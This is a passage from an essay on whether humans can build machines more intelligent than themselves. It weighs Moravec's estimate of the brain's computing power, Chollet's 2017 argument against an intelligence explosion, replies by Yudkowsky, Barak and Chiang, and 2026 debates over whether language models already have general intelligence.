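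Moravec had a reason to think that computers could eventually match every human skill, and it was the kind of reason that Dreyfus said was missing. He estimated that the retina does the work of about a billion computer instructions a second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so he put its total at about 10^14 instructions a second. If that is right, every human skill needs a finite amount of computing, and hardware will eventually supply it.

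A single modern AI chip can exceed 10^14 simple operations a second, yet robots still can't do most nursing or repair work, so hardware was not the only thing holding them back. Moravec's picture of rising water also implies a single water level, with the low ground always flooding first. That fits chess and table tennis fairly well but fits persuasion badly. Moravec considered persuasion a peak, yet machines out-argued debate champions while they were still failing at ordinary office work.

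People still cite tasks that machines do worse than humans as evidence against superintelligence. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. Other mathematicians would have to check such a proof before anyone could rely on it, but Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that it was a strange kind of superintelligence that could not drive a car everywhere a person can, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. Somebody answered that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). LeCun's example is good evidence against general superiority if driving counts as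 an intellectual task. Otherwise, it mainly shows that machines learn inefficiently.

### When a task stops counting

Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. People had called chess the height of intellect, but once computers played it well, many decided it was only calculation. The blog post *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) mentions that many people consider their dog more intelligent than ChatGPT. A definition that ranks the dog higher must give almost no weight to mathematics or writing.

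If people stop counting a task as a test of intelligence only because a machine has mastered it, no machine could ever count as smarter than its makers, and the design-limit argument becomes true by definition. But there can be a good reason to drop a task. Deep Blue disproved Hofstadter's guess that beating everyone at chess takes general intelligence, so it no longer made sense to treat chess as a test of it.

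The psychologist Steven Pinker defended two critics of language models, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, on similar grounds. He argued that scientists should not commit permanently to one test for a question, because they need more sensitive instruments as they learn more. This seems right, provided the critics say in advance what a new test measures and what they would conclude if a machine passed it.

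New tests also give a distorted picture of what machines can do, because designers choose tasks at which machines fail. Suppose machines fail at 200 of 1,000 tasks, and a designer makes a test from 100 of those failures. Machines score 0%. A year later they have mastered half of the 200, including half of those on the test. Their test score has risen to 50%, but their share of all the tasks has risen only from 80% to 90%. The designer then makes a new test from the remaining failures, and the score is 0% again. Whether machines fail at 200 tasks or two, a sceptic can say that there is always a test they fail, and an optimist can say that they soon do well on every test.

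The growing difficulty of finding such tasks is more informative. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that we will know artificial general intelligence has arrived when nobody can make up tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. He and his colleagues have had increasing trouble doing so. According to ARC Prize, they expected before the release of ARC-AGI-3 that AI would need far more moves than people even in the games it completed, but GPT-6 Astra needed fewer. For its next tests, the organisation is considering open-ended innovation and the ability of AI to improve itself, which most people would fail as well.

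### One system that passes many tests

Each of the early victories needed its own program, so Deep Blue could not play *Jeopardy!* and Watson could not play chess. A single language model now writes proofs, repairs software, translates and argues. At least for those tasks, the argument no longer has to credit one machine with the successes of several, and the model's makers have a weaker claim to each success as their own. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark barred hand-made strategies from its main ranking for this reason. According to The Decoder, the aim was to measure the model's intelligence rather than the human intelligence that went into a system for one task.

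People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever the scores have in common "general intelligence". If the scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.8, one test accounts for 64% (0.8²) of the variation in the other. *Defining Intelligence* proposes to define artificial general intelligence in the same way, by the variation that AI systems' scores share across tasks. The paper also warns that current training methods may produce "artificial achievement" instead of intelligence, much as a coached pupil can do well in an exam without being any brighter.

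Beating humans at a wide range of tasks would be very strong evidence of greater intelligence if developers had not prepared the system for those tasks. Suppose a system did better than the best humans at 50 intellectual tasks drawn at random from all such tasks. If it were better at only 94% of all such tasks, it would win all 50 about 4.5% of the time (0.94^50), so we could be fairly confident that its true share was above 94%. But nobody draws the tasks at random, and developers know roughly what the popular benchmarks test. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index come closer to a fair sample of paid work, but the best system still lost to the freelancers on most of them.

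### Chollet's billions of failures

Chollet made the most careful recent case for a design limit in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. His main target was runaway self-improvement, but he began with human designers. Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* quotes the central passage. The whole argument goes roughly like this:

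1. Billions of people have lived, and none of them has designed an intelligence greater than their own.
2. Therefore a single human brain, on its own, cannot do it.
3. What a brain can achieve depends mostly on its surroundings, including language, books, computers and other people.
4. Civilisation as a whole may therefore create machines more intelligent than any single person.
5. But such a machine would also be only one part of civilisation, so it could not design its own superior any more than one of us can.

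In the forum thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a commenter objected that reasoning from past failures in this way would rule out solving any unsolved problem. By 1900, for instance, billions of people had lived and none had flown an aeroplane. Failures are still evidence if people were really trying, but hardly any of Chollet's billions were trying. Nobody had an electronic computer before the 1940s, and only a tiny share of the people who have lived since then have worked on AI.

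Even if every life counted as an attempt, the conclusion would be much weaker than Chollet's. Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/(N + 2) that the next attempt succeeds after N failures. With 100 billion failures, that is about one in 100 billion. But by the same rule, the chance that the next M attempts all fail as well is

(N + 1) / (N + M + 1).

If M equals N, this is almost exactly one half. Someone who knew only that 100 billion people had failed should give about even odds that at least one of the next 100 billion would succeed.

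The words "on its own" also make the claim less interesting, since no brain could design an airliner on its own either. Chollet's evidence gives no special reason to think intelligence is harder to build than other complicated things.

### Yudkowsky's and Barak's replies

Chollet argued that an IQ of 170 hardly seems to bring more success than one of 130, and noted that the physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of 126. If greater intelligence gave people greater power over the world, he argued, the cleverest would already be solving the problems that defeat everyone else. In the reply that MIRI published, Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that human brains are too alike for us to learn much from this comparison. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times the size of other people's, and he could not have had complicated mental machinery that they lacked. If such machinery needed ten genes, each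 carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would inherit all ten, so natural selection would have had little chance to assemble it.

Yudkowsky preferred to compare humans with chimpanzees. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, yet people have walked on the Moon. Inferring the limits of all possible minds from the cleverest chimpanzees would have ruled out a Moon landing.

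Yudkowsky also objected to the last step of Chollet's argument. To show that no single machine could outdo civilisation at designing AI, Chollet would need a rule that no single agent can get much further with a problem than civilisation has. He thought Deep Blue already refuted such a rule. AlphaGo Zero is a better example, because it went beyond what Go players had worked out over the centuries. Anyone who thinks AI design is an exception has to explain why.

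One possible explanation is that AlphaGo Zero needed only the rules of Go and computing power, whereas AI designers need experiments, data and new chips, which many people have to provide. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that AI was already helping to build its successors that August, but people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing centres. This is a good reason to expect a machine to need help for some time, but it does not show that the help must always come from people, or that the machine can't be the most intelligent member of the team.

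The computer scientist Boaz Barak was more sympathetic to the essay, though he disagreed with its title. He shared the view that intelligence alone seldom explains why someone changes history. But he disputed Chollet's claim that science advances at a roughly constant pace because obstacles grow as fast as our tools improve. Barak argued that science has been speeding up because each advance supplies tools for the next. Quantum physics, for example, helps people build computers, which then help people do physics. He added that anyone who could simulate a population of average people, larger and faster than the real one, would speed up discovery. Yudkowsky agreed with Chollet that science had not accelerated much in recent decades, but he blamed human bureaucracy, which he did not expect to slow a machine.

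### What Chollet concedes

Chollet allows that civilisation may create a machine more intelligent than any single person. He thereby gives up the design limit for individuals and teams, because every engineer who worked on such a machine would have helped to build something smarter than themselves. He can still say that no engineer built it alone, but hardly anyone claimed that one would.

He might also hold that the machine could never surpass civilisation as a whole. That claim is much weaker than what most people mean when they say that nobody can build something smarter than themselves. The argument from billions of failures does not support it either, because there has been only one civilisation and it has been trying for less than a century. A personal blog post, *Link (+ scattered notes): Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, points out that Chollet's reasoning rules out only a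 lone superintelligence that appears out of nowhere. It does not rule out a society of many machines, which a developer can create by running a million copies of one program.

Chollet's later remarks are mostly about how to tell whether a machine is intelligent. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he argues that enthusiasm for ever larger models blurred the line between memorised skill and general intelligence, and he expects progress to come from systems that adapt to new problems. In a comment that Simon Willison reprinted in 2025, he called the first ARC-AGI test the simplest possible check for such adaptability, so even a machine that passed it might have little. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, he said that any rapid rise in scores would mean real progress towards general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI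 arrives*. Scores did rise rapidly within six months. Chollet does not withdraw his 2017 argument in these remarks, but they and the rise in scores are hard to reconcile with much confidence that people cannot build a generally intelligent machine.

### Chiang's doubt

In *Why computers won't make themselves smarter* (2021), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang doubted that being intelligent enables anyone to produce greater intelligence. Believers in an intelligence explosion imagine something like a person with an IQ of 300 working out how to raise someone else's to 350, and that person then working out how to reach 400. Chiang reasoned that if this were possible, we should already see it at lower IQs, where it ought to be easier. Yet people with IQs of 130 or 160 have not found a way to raise someone else's from 70 to 100, or to make animals more intelligent.

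He did not claim to have proved that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He compared the believers to St Anselm, who defined God as the greatest being anyone can conceive and inferred that God must exist. One can reject that inference without denying that God exists. Similarly, defining an "ultraintelligent machine" gives us no reason to think we can build one.

The blog post *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* replies that Chiang's steps are too big. An improvement from 300 to 301 is easier to imagine, and fifty such steps would reach 350. This reply works only if each small step remains possible after the last one, which is the point in dispute.

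A better reply is to apply Chiang's own test to machines. People can hardly alter a living brain. Schooling helps, and so does iodine for children who lack it, but nobody can copy a brain, change a million connections and keep the version that scores higher. Engineers routinely do this with neural networks. If people can increase intelligence by working on it, we should see them succeed first at the low end, with machines that start far below the human level, and we have. Models have gone from near zero to above typical human scores on several tests in a year or two. Chiang could answer that scores are not intelligence, or that the machines did not improve themselves. The second answer would leave his doubts about an intelligence explosion intact, but it would not support the design-limit argument, which is about what people can build.

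Chiang also mocked the idea of hidden "intelligence knobs" that we could turn without understanding how the system works. But training somewhat resembles this, since developers have often made a model more capable by adding computing power and data without knowing in detail why it helped. Chiang attributes progress to billions of people using better and better tools. Chollet would agree, but this explanation doesn't rule out one of those tools becoming more intelligent than any of its users.

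### Is general intelligence already here?

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. They meant human-level intelligence, the flexible competence that ordinary individuals have. As Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, they arranged the evidence in three tiers:

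- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation. In one 2025 experiment, people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.
- Expert level: olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans have made either.

They concluded that the best models had reached the first two. Their main principle was to demand no more of a machine than of a person. Nobody expects one person to know everything, people confidently misremember things, and Stephen Hawking's disability did not make him less intelligent. They also rejected the complaint that models learn inefficiently, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took one. Chollet's definition implies that the faster learner is more intelligent.

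Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that Chen and his colleagues had confused success on tests with intelligence. They noted that pigeons had learned to recognize people in photographs, even in photographs they had never seen, yet no one concluded that pigeons reason abstractly. In another experiment, language models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings, but when the evidence was thin, people withheld judgment while the models tended to answer confidently. Quattrociocchi and colleagues added that models lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work.

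Their examples show that very different processes can produce the same answer. The difference matters when it leads to mistakes in new situations, as overconfidence often does, but those mistakes will show up in the machine's behaviour, where a better test can catch them. If a machine never made such mistakes, its different process would be a poor reason to rank it below its makers. Some of the other evidence is also weaker than it looks. For example, the estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in ten years is a forecast, not a measurement.

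The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, he pointed out that a large enough look-up table could give a sensible reply to every message, yet people would call its programmers intelligent, not the table. If the vocabulary were 10,000 words, a table of replies to every 20-word message would need 10^80 entries, about one for each atom in the observable universe. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant because his point is about what "intelligent" means. But somebody or something has to fill in the table. If people wrote every entry, they must have known every answer, and the design limit would hold for that machine. If the table contained correct proofs that no mathematician had ever found, the credit would belong to whatever worked them out.

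Other critics were more worried about the definition. Daniel Story noted in the same discussion that Chen and his colleagues began by requiring a machine to do almost every cognitive task that a human can, but later dismissed the demand for tasks that need a body as bias towards humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term with its own history. The philosopher Martin Peterson, by contrast, found the article fairly convincing.

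The companies' claims have been looser still. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of GPT-6 Astra that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, disagreed and said AGI was still two or three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He had said in April that models still needed better memory, more consistent reasoning and the ability to keep learning from experience. The inability to keep learning is probably the most serious of these gaps when comparing models with their makers, because an engineer who watches a model fail can remember the lesson next week, while the model usually can't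 learn from the failure until its makers train it again.
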